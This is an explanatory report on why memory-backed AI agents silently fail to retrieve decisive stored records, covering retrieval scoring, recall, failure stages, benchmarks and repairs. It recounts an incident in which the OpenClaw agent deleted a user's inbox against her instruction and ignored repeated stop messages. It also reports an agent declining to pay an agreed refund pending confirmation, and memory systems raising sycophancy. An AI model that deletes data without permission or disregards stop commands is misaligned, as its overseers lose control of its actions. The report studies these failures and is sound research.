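# Silent retrieval omissions in memory-backed AI agents: causes, measurement and disclosure

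## How agents retrieve from memory, and what a silent omission is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service, and sometimes changing things in the world. Many agents also have a memory store of past conversations, notes and documents, kept outside the model in files or a database. The agent rarely reads the whole store before it acts. Instead, a search step selects a few records for the model to work from. A silent omission occurs when the search misses a record that should have changed the decision, and the agent answers or acts as though its evidence were complete.

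### Why the records sit outside the model

A language model answers using what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and the text in front of it, called its context. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. For the company's larger models, the limit is a million tokens, or several long novels (a token is a word or part of one, around four characters of English). Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "begins with a fresh context window", according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Anything the agent needs from an earlier session therefore has to be brought into the new window.

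The simplest remedy is to paste the whole history back in every time, which works for a small store but gets expensive for a large one. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens, with no surcharge for length. At that rate, a 900,000-token history costs $4.50 each time the model reads it, before any discount for reuse, and an agent may call the model dozens of times in one task. Reading five 100-token notes instead costs a quarter of a cent. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot".

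Developers could instead train the model further on past events. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists three objections: it takes heavy computation, the model may lose general abilities, and nobody has a reliable way to roll back an error. A record in an external store persists between sessions, and a person can correct or delete it without changing anything else.

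Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, counts five families of memory design, one of which is retrieval from a store. Within that family, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, describe the simplest and most widely used form, in which the system searches independent pieces of text by similarity. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the agent instead sees a list of files and chooses which to open, without similarity scores. A file it doesn't open contributes only its name.

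### One retrieval cycle

Suppose a woman's assistant has stored 500 notes over time. She types, "Book the boiler service for next week." One of the notes, from her kitchen refit, reads, "New heating unit: two-year guarantee, void if anyone except our installer opens it."

The cycle began when the system wrote that note. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compares three common ways to write memories. A system can keep raw chunks of conversation, have a language model extract separate facts, such as the heating note, or have it summarize each session in a paragraph.

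The system next needs a query, the text it searches with. This is often the user's message, but some agents compose their own search phrase. The retriever, the component that picks records for a query, then scores every note against it. There are two standard ways to score them.

The textbook section *Okapi BM25* describes a method that scores a record by the query words it contains. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, repeated words raise it further, and the formula adjusts for the length of the record. The basic rarity weight is the logarithm of the number of records divided by the number that contain the word. If 5 of the 500 notes contain "boiler" and 100 contain "week", then "boiler" has a weight of ln(100), about 4.6, and "week" has a weight of ln(5), about 1.6. The heating note shares no words with the request, so it scores zero.

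The other method compares embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text (1,536 of them in the set-up that Yuan and colleagues used). Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The retriever treats each list as a direction in space and scores a record by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the query's. The score is 1 when the directions are the same and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. "Heating unit" and "boiler" probably have fairly similar embeddings, so the note does better with this method, though notes that mention boiler services outright score higher.

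Yuan and colleagues describe cosine scoring as the default in most deployed memory systems. They also tested a hybrid, which pools the best candidates from BM25 and cosine scoring and has a second language model re-rank them. The same model answered the same 1,540 questions about long conversations with each method, so the differences in accuracy came from which records it was given. Average accuracy was 57.1% with BM25, 73.4% with cosine scoring and 77.2% with the hybrid.

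After scoring, the system applies a top-k cutoff, which puts only the k best-scoring records into the context. Yuan and colleagues set k at 5. Suppose the boiler request brings back last year's invoice from a local plumber, the plumber's phone number, a reminder that the boiler needs a yearly service, a complaint about the noise it makes, and the woman's preference for morning appointments. The heating note ranks seventh. Because the cutoff depends only on rank, it excludes this warning just as it would a trivial note. The model reads the five notes, books the plumber for Tuesday at nine, and confirms the appointment.

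Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, write this arrangement as two steps. Leaving out a symbol for the retriever's settings, they are:

M̂ = Retrieve(M; q)

a = LLM(q, M̂)

M is the whole store, q is the query, M̂ is the small set of records retrieved, and a is the answer. M appears only in the first line because the model never receives the whole store.

If two different stores yield the same M̂ for a query, the model gets the same input from both, and its answer cannot depend on the difference between them. If the heating note were deleted from the woman's store, for example, an embedding retriever would still return the same five notes. The model therefore cannot distinguish a store that contains the guarantee from one that doesn't, unless the retriever also passes along some information about what it left out.

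Agents that work in steps can search again with different words. Jiang and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, with a new query at each step, and the memory still affects the output only through a retrieval term. A second search can retrieve the missing note, but an agent that already has five plausible notes about the boiler has little reason to run one.

### Recall and its unseen denominator

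Information retrieval, the field that studies search, has two standard measures of search quality, precision and recall. *Retrieval Evaluation*, by Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, uses R for the set of relevant documents and A for the set that the system returned. Precision is |R ∩ A| / |A|, the share of returned documents that are relevant. Recall is |R ∩ A| / |R|, the share of relevant documents that the system returned.

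Suppose the woman asks what she spent on the house last year. Forty of her 500 notes record one of those expenses. The retriever returns ten notes, and eight of them are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not retrieved | 32 | 458 | 490 |
| Whole store | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Eight of the 10 retrieved records are relevant, so precision is 80%. Memory holds 40 relevant records, so recall is only 20%. With a cutoff of ten, even a perfect retriever would reach at most 25%. The agent adds up the eight expenses and reports a total that is far too low, even though most of the evidence it read was on topic.

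The agent can check the top row of the table itself, since all ten records are in its context. Yuan and colleagues measured precision this way, using a language model to judge each retrieved record in turn. With raw conversation chunks and cosine scoring, about a quarter of the records passed. The agent can't measure recall this way, because recall depends on the total number of relevant records in the store, and most of those are in the second row. If the store had held only those eight relevant notes, recall would have been 100%, and the top row would look the same.

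The difficulty is much older than AI agents. *A Framework for Evaluating the Retrieval Effectiveness of Search Engines* (2015) states that recall cannot be calculated outside studies that use test collections, because the calculation requires knowing the total number of relevant documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), on the searches that lawyers run through documents for litigation, makes the same point about any real collection. Searchers can still estimate recall by going back to the documents they did not retrieve and checking a sample.

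### Relevant and decisive records

Whether low recall does harm depends on which records are missing, so records that are merely relevant to a question need a different term from those that should settle or change the outcome.

A record is relevant if it bears on the question or task. Yuan and colleagues asked their judge whether each record contained information that could directly help produce the correct answer. Last year's invoice and the plumber's phone number both pass this test.

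A decisive record is one whose presence in the context should change the answer or the action. Li and colleagues build their test cases around a similar condition, which they call necessity. The model must need the record to answer safely, correctly or appropriately, as it needs to know about a nut allergy when the user asks for a macaron recipe. Decisive records often forbid or cancel something. *Knowing the Store* (2026) describes a user who plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. An agent that retrieves the plan but not the cancellation will answer as if the hike were still on.

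Because of the word "should" in that definition, the heating note is decisive even if the model would have ignored it and called the plumber anyway. A competent assistant who read it would have held off. Whether a note is decisive also depends on the task and on what is already in the context. The heating note is decisive for booking a boiler service but not for choosing a film, and it would not be decisive if another note with the same warning had already reached the context.

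Some questions can only be answered from several records together. To find out whether the guarantee is still running, the agent needs the heating note and the date of the refit, which might be in a note that reads "Kitchen finished 14 March, paid the balance." A sufficient set is a set of records that together settle the question, whether or not each one ranked high. The date note would rank very low for a request about boilers, and on its own it should not change the answer. Qiu describes the general pattern in *Bridge Starvation*. The query names one thing, but the answer depends on a chain of facts leading away from it. A single search finds the first link but none of the later ones, because the query never mentions them.

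### Four conditions for a silent omission

A silent omission occurs when all of the following hold:

1. The record is in the store.
2. The record is decisive for the question or action at hand.
3. The record does not reach the context before the model answers or acts.
4. The output gives no sign that evidence may be missing.

The boiler booking meets all four. Dropping them one at a time shows what each contributes.

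Suppose first that the heating note was never in the store. Perhaps the woman never mentioned the guarantee, or the system summarised that conversation as "kitchen refit finished, pleased with the result". The agent makes the same booking from the same five notes, and she still loses the guarantee. A better search would not have prevented this. The fix is to change what the system writes down, or to ask her.

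Suppose instead that the note is in the store, but the expiry date written in it shows that the guarantee ran out a year ago. The search still missed a relevant note, so recall is lower, but the booking is fine.

Misses of this harmless kind may be very common. In *MemAudit*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents help 50 simulated users with everyday tasks, then tried to reconstruct facts about each user from the agent's memory, first using the whole store and then using only the five records that the system's own search returned. With Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations, they recovered 66% of the disclosed facts from the whole store but 48% from the search results. With A-Mem, which keeps linked notes, the figures were 66% and 57%. An ordinary search therefore missed a lot of information that was in the store. Yet the agents completed more than 99.8% of their tasks, and an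 agent with no memory did as well as the best of them, so the tasks can hardly have depended on the missing facts.

In the third variation, the note is decisive and ranks in the top five, but the model books the plumber anyway. This is a utilization failure, because the model received the evidence and did not use it properly. The woman suffers the same loss, but the warning appears in the log of what the model read. In a silent omission, the log shows five sensible notes and a sensible booking, with no sign of the warning.

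In the final case, the search misses the note as before, but the agent writes: "I found last year's plumber. I have read five of your notes and have not looked for any guarantee or service contract. Shall I book?" Retrieval has not improved, but the woman may now remember the installer's warning before anyone opens the boiler.

Under the fourth condition, a sign counts only if it concerns the evidence behind the particular answer or action. A standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes does not count, because it appears even when nothing is missing. *Drawing on Memory* (2026) includes a more specific protocol, in which the agent replies "I don't have that information stored" when a search finds nothing. This would not have helped with the boiler, because that search found five notes. The wording is also too strong, since a search can miss an answer that is in the store. "I searched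 and found nothing" would be accurate whether or not the answer was stored.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) uses the term differently. It reports a "silent omission rate" for answers that leave out critical information because a preference stored in memory influenced them. In this report, a silent omission occurs when the decisive record never reaches the model.

The last two of the four conditions are also easier for an outsider to check, because a log of the agent's context and output is enough. To check the first two, the outsider has to know what else was in the store and judge whether it should have changed the decision. The agent's own record includes neither the rest of the store nor that judgment.

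## How a retrieval omission differs from other memory failures

A retrieval omission can look the same to the user as other memory failures, but it needs a different repair. The woman with the new heating unit would lose her guarantee whether her assistant failed to retrieve the warning, never saved it, deleted it in a clean-up, or retrieved it and called the plumber anyway. In each case, she sees only a confirmation for Tuesday at nine. A better search can recover a note that ranked seventh and was left out, but not one that was never saved or has been deleted, and it doesn't help if the model retrieves the note but doesn't act on it.

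*WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into writing, maintenance, retrieval and use. Disclosure adds a fifth stage, because an agent with incomplete evidence can still tell the user that some is missing.

| Stage | How the heating note could fail | Where an investigator would find the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The system never saves the guarantee | In the original conversation only |
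| Retention | A clean-up deletes the note, or a summary drops the condition | In an older copy of the store, if one exists |
| Retrieval | The note ranks seventh and the cutoff excludes it | In the store, but not in the log of what the model read |
| Use | The model reads the note and books the plumber | In the log of what the model read |
| Disclosure | The agent does not mention that it read only five notes | Wherever the earlier failure left it |

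### Lost before any search

A write failure occurs when the system omits or changes information as it saves it to memory. Yuan and colleagues warned the model in their fact-extraction prompt that "missing a fact means it's lost forever". *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems on synthetic conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions. Models with a memory system agreed with the mistaken user up to 40% more often than models that had the full conversation in context. The error analysis points to the writing stage, where the systems saved snippets of what the user had said and dropped the context that corrected it. An investigator who looked only at the store would find the misconception recorded clearly and confidently, without the correction.

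A wrong record at least leaves a trail. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted errors at single stages of a memory system and followed them to the answer. Planted distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When the researchers instead made the search miss a record, in 289 cases, the agent answered 45% of the questions wrongly, with no bad record for anyone to trace. (They had no comparison run for the misses, so the agent might have failed some of those questions anyway.)

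Retention fails when the system saves a record and later loses it. A store with a size limit has to discard something, and the obvious rule is to keep whatever resembles the current query. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* describes how this rule can discard prerequisites, the records that an answer depends on but that look unrelated to the question. The note "Kitchen finished 14 March" is a prerequisite of this kind, since nothing in it suggests boilers or guarantees. In the paper's synthetic benchmark, the system kept complete chains of evidence 3% of the time when it compared texts by their words and 23% of the time when it used sentence embeddings. A rule that also protected records one link away raised those figures to 90% and 100%, although it performed worse under some budgets and at some scales.

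A system can also keep outdated records. Liu and colleagues counted an update as successful only if the system saved the new version and removed or overwrote the old one. The ten systems they tested succeeded on 53% to 59% of updates. They failed on the rest mostly because they added new records and left the obsolete ones in place.

### Missed by the search

In a retrieval omission, the relevant record is still in the store, but the search does not return it. In one example from *MemFail* (2026), a woman called Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search returned a record that she writes "only during certain visits to places" and another about her postcard collection. When asked whether she would write from a coastal resort far from where she grew up, the model answered that she might, but the correct answer was no. The model's answer expressed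 uncertainty about Amara's habits but gave no sign that a more specific record existed.

*MemTrace* (2026) describes the same failure in a case where a user asked how many items of clothing they had to pick up or return. The search found the note about a blazer at the dry cleaner's but missed both notes about a pair of boots, so the model answered "one". Such an answer agrees with everything the model read, so an investigator can find the error only by checking the memory store.

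### Read but not used, invented, or concealed

A utilization failure is visible in the log of what the model read. Fabrication is a separate failure that can happen whether or not the search worked. If the search misses a stored delivery address, for example, the agent may invent one, so that a fabrication follows an omission. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya had three annotators label 500 questions about long-term memory, and found invented answers even where the correct answer was already in the context. They use "omission" for cases where the model signals that retrieval failed, which is close to the opposite of a silent omission.

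An investigator can tell fabrication from silent omission by comparing the output with the context. A fabricated claim has no support in the context, but after a silent omission every sentence can still be faithful to the records the model read, as with the plumber's phone number and the preference for mornings.

An agent deliberately conceals something only when it has the information, or has reason to think its evidence is incomplete, and chooses not to say so. The assistant that booked the plumber never received the heating note, so it could not have hidden the note. The word "silent" describes the agent's output, not its intent.

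An agent can also fail a memory test even when it has the relevant record and explains what it is doing with it. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents customer-service tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as an agreed refund. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the remembered amount but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the figure was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. The benchmark scored this as a failed task.

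### Hard cases

In another *MemTrace* case, a birdwatcher's memory store held an old count of 27 species and a later total of 32. The search returned the 27 but missed the 32, which is a silent omission if the answer gives no warning. If the search had returned both and the model had chosen the 27, that would be a utilization failure. If the system had never saved the 32, that would be a writing failure. The user gets the same wrong number in all three cases. Missing the 27 would have done no harm if the search had returned the 32.

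**A record hidden by access rights.** Suppose the heating note belongs to the woman's husband, and the assistant has no permission to read his notes. If the household shares one store, the note is in the store, but a permission filter removes it from the results before it reaches the context. If the output gives no sign of this, it is a silent omission, even though the retriever worked as intended. If his notes are in a separate system that the assistant can't search, the first condition isn't met, because the note isn't in the assistant's store. The remedy in the shared case is disclosure, but it needs careful wording, because "a note you can't see forbids this booking" reveals part of the note.

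*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) lists timeouts among the ordinary faults of the tools that agents rely on. When a memory lookup times out, the software may pass an error message to the model. If the agent then books the plumber without mentioning the error, the model had evidence of a gap and didn't report it. If the software turns the timeout into an empty list, the model can't tell the fault from a search that found nothing. Both bookings count as silent omissions because the fourth condition concerns only the output.

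A retrieval omission does no harm if the decisive detail also appears elsewhere in the context. If the woman's request had ended "and remember that only the installer may open the unit", missing the note would not have mattered. Amara's retrieved record was nearly a duplicate of the missing one, but it wasn't enough because it had lost the word "hometown".

When a long task fills the context window, some agents replace the older part with a summary. This process, called compaction, can drop an instruction that the model had already read.

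The best-known example comes from Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta and had connected her email to OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, dates the episode to 23 February 2026. In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". The agent started deleting emails, and she described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). Screenshots show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it kept working, and she had to end the process on the computer that ran it.

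The deletion is well documented, but the explanation that the agent lost an instruction is Yue's own diagnosis, which later reports repeat. She had some doubt about it because, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction when she removed all the ones she could find from the agent's files. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after it received new messages telling it to stop.

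If her diagnosis is right, the type of failure depends on whether her original message survived. If only the summary remained, this was a retention failure, and no search could have recovered her instruction. If the full conversation was still in a file the agent could have searched, this was a silent omission, because a decisive record was in the store but didn't reach the context when the agent acted. It is unclear from Yue's account which happened.

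### Which stage fails most often

Several research groups have tried to measure how much each stage contributes. Yuan and colleagues tested every combination of their three ways of writing memories and the three retrieval methods, using questions from LoCoMo, a set of ten conversations of about 600 turns each. They found that scores differed by 20 points between BM25 and the hybrid (57.1% and 77.2%), while the write strategy made a difference of 3 to 8 points.

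The study's raw-chunk results are the easiest to interpret because a store of raw conversation keeps nearly all the detail, and the study's "retrieval failure" category includes questions for which the store lacked the necessary detail. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is calculated from them.

| Retrieval method | Retrieval failure | Utilization failure | Hallucination | Retrieval's share of errors |
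|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 35.3% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 87% |
| Cosine | 15.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 71% |
| Hybrid | 11.4% | 6.2% | 1.2% | 61% |

Retrieval is the main source of error in every row, but its share falls as the search improves. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can fill in the details of a tool call from memory, reports the same shift. The stronger systems it tested more often retrieved the evidence but failed to use it, though retrieval misses remained the largest category.

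The claim that write strategy matters little has limited support. Under BM25, accuracy ranged from 49.4% with extracted facts to 62.7% with summaries, a gap of 13 points. BM25 also accounts for most of the 20-point spread between retrieval methods. Without it, the other two methods differ by less than 4 points on average, while the write strategies differ by nearly 8. A developer who already uses embeddings might therefore gain more from changing what the system saves than from changing how it retrieves. These results come from one model, GPT-5-mini, given five records at a time.

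Ma and colleagues compared the whole store with the top five results to separate facts that the system never wrote from facts that it couldn't reach. With Mem0, a third of the disclosed facts were missing even from the whole-store reconstruction. The reader also failed to recover a third of the facts from a system that saved every turn of the conversation verbatim, so much of what looks like a failure to write may be a failure to interpret stored evidence. Some of the loss may also be mislabelled, since human reviewers could confirm that the user had disclosed the fact in only 22 of 30 cases that Ma and colleagues had attributed to memory.

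With Mem0, the search reduced the recovery score for one-off events by the largest proportion. On a scale from 0 to 1, that score fell from 0.42 with the whole store to 0.24 with the top five search results, while the score for preferences about how to receive help fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. A warning that came up once, during a kitchen refit, is more like a one-off event than a preference of this kind.

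In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) studied six agents that could search repeatedly while answering 830 hard questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. All six used the same retriever. Human annotators had marked documents sufficient to derive the answer as "gold". Liu and Zhu classified a failed run as a retrieval gap if the agent never retrieved a gold document, and as a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of failures for five agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6.

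On 366 questions, some agents found gold evidence and others didn't. The agents that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. All the agents used the same retriever, so the differences between them came from the queries they wrote.

Mishra and Mishra's results point the other way. In their hardest tasks, the user revised a fact partway through, and the agent had to act on the latest version. With embedding retrieval, the latest value reached GPT-4.1 mini's context in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. They call the share of those 55 episodes in which it did not, 0.45, the Ignore Rate. This rate is an upper bound because their software searched the agent's tool calls for the value and could miss it if the agent had reformatted it. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the software on seven, and in all seven the agent had used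 the value.

"Ignore" is also too harsh for some of these cases. The search often returned the old and new values without showing which was current, and an agent that asked the user about it was counted as ignoring the fact. Systems that overwrote the old value did much better, which suggests that part of this utilization failure began as a retention failure. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) similarly notes that the memory system often contributes to its own category of "reading errors", because the system determines which evidence is shown and how it is presented.

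### The claim that most errors follow correct retrieval

Zhang's November 2026 review states that "most memory-system errors occur after the right memory was retrieved" but gives no figures. The source it cites is *Epistemic Robustness of Large Language Models under Interaction*, an unpublished manuscript by Li, Krishnan and Padman about sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and related failures.

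The original evidence for the claim may be in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which examined whether errors on existing memory benchmarks come mainly from failed retrieval or from wrong answers after successful retrieval. This is a guess based on the shared subject. If it is right, the claim comes from research on how memories mislead models, which focuses on failures after retrieval. One *MemSyco-Bench* experiment involved no search, so retrieval couldn't fail. An incorrect user memory was placed directly before a factual question, and accuracy fell for all three models.

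Differences between the tasks therefore explain part of the disagreement. LoCoMo questions mostly test whether the system can find information in a long conversation. In Mishra and Mishra's hard tasks, the store holds two versions of a fact and the agent has to pick the right one.

The search budget also affects how many runs end in a retrieval gap. In Liu and Zhu's study, after five searches, Tongyi DeepResearch had found a gold document in 29% of its runs and GLM 5.1 in 52%. Over full runs, the rates for the six agents ranged from 60% to 86%. Stopping every agent after five searches would have turned many successes and utilization gaps into retrieval gaps.

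Definitions may matter most. Kimi K2.6's retrieval share was 48% under Liu and Zhu's main rule, but excluding runs that ended without an answer lowers it to 24%. Counting failed runs that found only some of the gold documents as retrieval failures raises it to about 63%, and counting them this way is reasonable when the answer needs a sufficient set. The same runs can therefore support either side of the dispute. Excluding unanswered runs makes sense for silent omissions, because an agent that gives no answer hasn't presented its evidence as complete.

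The way a study selects failures can also exclude silent omissions. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,243 failed searches by root cause. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers. They kept only failures that annotators could explain from the log of the run. That is sensible for a benchmark that tests automated auditors, but an agent that misses a decisive document and reasons well from the rest may leave nothing in the log that explains the failure.

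None of these attributions measures silence directly. Yuan and colleagues prompted the model to say if the memories were insufficient but to try its best anyway, and they graded only whether the answer was right. In some of their retrieval failures, the model may have admitted that it had too little evidence, so those omissions would not count as silent.

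## Why a stored record that matters is not retrieved

The heating note missed the cutoff because six other notes scored higher against a request to book a boiler service. A retriever scores how closely each record resembles the query, and developers rely on the records a task needs to resemble it too. Some needed records don't. Others score fairly well but are displaced by near-duplicates, or are dropped at a later step before reaching the model.

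### Records that don't resemble the request

A stored record can matter to a request on a different topic. Suppose a user mentions owning a cat and asks, weeks later, whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are toxic to cats, so the assistant should warn against them. But the note is about a cat and the request is about flowers, so retrieval may miss the note.

Li and colleagues use this example to define an implicit association, which has three conditions. A good answer must depend on the memory (the necessity condition described earlier), the memory and the query must be far apart by the usual measures of similarity, and background knowledge must connect them, here a fact of veterinary medicine.

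Similarity search depends on what Li and colleagues call the retrieval hypothesis, which holds that a relevance score computed from the query can find any memory the query needs. They limit the hypothesis to the low-compute scores that real systems use, because a system could otherwise make it true by having a language model read every memory for every query. The model that holds the knowledge about cats and lilies runs only after the retriever has chosen the records.

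Their benchmark, InMind, tests the hypothesis on 125 tasks. Language models wrote 1,000 candidate tasks, mostly from public sources such as US guidance on food allergens and workplace safety. Each had a personal fact, a direct question asking for that fact, and an indirect request whose answer should change because of it. The researchers discarded 700 candidates in which BM25 or a small embedding model, MiniLM, found an obvious match between the fact and the request. Further checks, including a review by human experts, left 113, and experts wrote another 12. For each task, the researchers planted the fact in a conversation of 47 sessions, let 38 more sessions pass, then posed both the question and the request.

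The study used three measures. Direct recall is the share of facts that a system could repeat when asked. Target recall is the share of indirect requests for which the fact reached the model's context. Application is the share of indirect requests for which the model's answer took the fact into account. A control condition placed the fact directly in the context. GPT-5-mini answered the questions and judged the answers.

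| Set-up | Direct recall | Target recall | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the context | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| Six memory systems, MiniLM | 76.0–99.2% | 0.8–5.6% | 3.2–8.8% |
| Six memory systems, larger embedding | 76.8–100% | 2.4–12.0% | 5.6–14.4% |
| Plain search of the conversation, larger embedding | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |

The model handled 105 of the 125 requests correctly when it was given the relevant fact. The best of the six memory systems handled 18. The systems had stored the facts, since they could repeat most of them when asked, and one could repeat them all. A user who asks her assistant "What am I allergic to?" will therefore get a reassuring answer, but it tells her little about whether the assistant will retrieve the allergy when she asks for a macaron recipe.

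Luck raised some of the application scores. With MiniLM, plain search delivered the fact for only one task, yet 12 answers passed, presumably because some included a general warning that happened to fit.

InMind doesn't show how often implicit associations arise in ordinary use, because the researchers selected tasks that lacked similarity cues. MiniLM's scores are low partly because they used it to help choose those tasks. The larger embedding model is a fairer test because they didn't use it for filtering, but it still retrieved the fact for at most 12% of requests.

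Searching repeatedly didn't help much either. A-RAG, one of the six systems, could take up to fifteen search steps, but it scored 4.8% with MiniLM and 7.2% with the larger embedding. Li and colleagues argue that even a query such as "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" would fail, because no stored note resembles it. The query "does the user keep a cat?" works, but an agent has to think of the hazard before it can write that query. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini might think of more hazards, but the study didn't test one.

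### Keeping some memories always visible

Li and colleagues tested a repair that removes the search. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrote a single text file of at most 200 lines about the user, and the system put the whole file into the context before every question. Application rose to 68.8% (86 of the 125 tasks), and direct recall was 98.4%.

The file worked because it contained the right facts. MemoryOS, one of the six systems, also places a user profile in every context, but the needed fact reached the model for only 7.2% of requests, even with the larger embedding. Li and colleagues call the choice of what to keep visible the routing problem. Existing systems choose facts by how recent they are or how often they come up, and neither criterion would select a cat that the user mentioned once.

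They present the file as a diagnostic and don't recommend it as a product. The file is limited to 200 lines, so there is less room for each fact as the history grows. Including a full profile in every context also exposes more private information than a narrow search does. The scoring rewarded warnings and didn't penalize needless ones, so an assistant that warned about everything could have scored well.

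### Recognising a document and finding it

InMind's gap between 84.0% and 14.4% has a counterpart in ordinary document search. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) compares how well a model recognises a relevant document on sight with how well search systems find such documents in a large collection. Its "oblique" queries describe something implicit in the document, such as an unstated opinion or a style of argument.

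The clearest of their five tasks uses transcripts of US congressional hearings. Each of the 254 queries describes one exchange by its tone or dynamic, without names, dates or quotations, and has only one correct passage among 213,650. An agent built on GPT-5.2 ran four rounds of searches for each query. The correct passage was in its first ten results for 18.5% of queries, and extending the list to 100 results did not raise that figure. The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a few hundred strong candidates to rank for each query, adding the correct passage where it was missing. GPT-5.2 ranked the correct passage in its top ten for 95.7% of queries.

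The second figure is an upper bound, because the researchers supplied the correct passage whenever the searches used to build the pool had missed it. In an actual search, a model can only recognise documents that an earlier step has retrieved. Having GPT-5.2 read the whole collection would avoid that step, but the passages total about 136 million tokens, which would cost roughly $680 per question at $5 per million.

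Rewriting the query improved retrieval on some tasks and worsened it on others. For the hearings, a rewrite by GPT-5.2 raised the share found in the first ten results from 7.9% to 10.2%. When the task was to find other passages by the same author, rewriting cut recall from 13.2% to 2.2%, perhaps because it kept the topic but discarded the style.

Another repair is to have a language model describe each document in advance, so that the implicit property appears in the index, but it is hard to write a useful description before knowing the question. Tchuindjo and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems that share a proof method. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit when relevant documents rank higher in the top ten. Descriptions written without knowledge of the queries raised the score from 0.098 to 0.138. Labels the researchers had made while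 building the benchmark raised it to 0.276, but those labels had also helped define which answers were correct.

*OBLIQ-Bench* has since prompted a specialised retriever, described in *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) and trained on synthetic oblique queries. It beat the best published search pipelines on four of the tasks, and narrowed but did not close the gap to the recognition ceiling.

Memory search can miss a relevant record partly because embeddings tend to follow literal wording. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) tested searches for mathematics problems that call for the same technique in different words. When the wording differed greatly, embedding search never ranked a correct problem first, although correct ones appeared further down. If a system passes only the top five results to the model, a relevant record ranked lower is left out.

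### Chains in which the query names only the first link

In the cat example, the store has no note that lilies are toxic to cats. In other cases, the store contains all the connecting facts, but the query mentions only the first. Suppose the woman with the new boiler asks, "Who do I call about the heating unit?" Answering her requires the heating note, which states that only the installer may open the unit, and two others: "Met our installer, Marta Quill" and "Marta's new number ends 0192". The query resembles the heating note but contains neither "installer" nor "Marta", so a single search is likely to miss the other two.

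This is the bridge starvation mentioned earlier, which Qiu reproduced with synthetic chains of two to five links in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The repair runs the same retriever more than once. After each pass, a language model reads the results and names one short bridge, such as "Marta Quill", for the next search. In the longest contexts, with 30 questions for each chain length, accuracy was 100% for two-link chains, 90% for three-link chains and 97% for four-link chains. The three- and four-link results were within three percentage points of the model's accuracy when it was given all the supporting facts directly.

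With five links, the share of supporting facts retrieved fell to 75%, and the model also had trouble combining the facts it did receive. The method gave no benefit on MuSiQue, an existing set of multi-step questions with short contexts, because a single search there already retrieved facts for the later links. It also isn't designed for questions that require adding up facts from many sessions, such as what the woman spent on her house in a year. It wouldn't help with the lilies either, because the first pass fails to find the note about the cat.

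### When near-duplicates fill the list

A top-k cutoff selects the k highest-scoring records, even if they repeat each other. In a long history, people mention the same things many times, so several versions of one fact can take up most of the k places.

In *Recall What Is Missing*, Feng and Fan (2026) traced a case in which a user asked, "How many years older is my grandma than me?" The system could pass ten memories to the model. The first-ranked memory gave the grandmother's age as 75, and the sixth repeated it in a description of her 75th birthday party. The memory that gave the user's own age, 32, ranked eleventh, so the model did not receive it and could not calculate 75 − 32 = 43. Of the two models tested, one answered 1 and the other 52.

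Their repair, MemPursuit, chooses each memory for what it adds to those already chosen. It starts with the memory most similar to the query, then tries to rebuild the query's embedding as a weighted average of the chosen memories' embeddings. The part it can't rebuild is called the residual:

r = f(q) − Σ αₘ f(m)

Here f(q) is the query's embedding, each f(m) is the embedding of a chosen memory, and the weights αₘ are non-negative and sum to one. The method next selects the memory whose embedding has the highest dot product with r, then recalculates all the weights and repeats.

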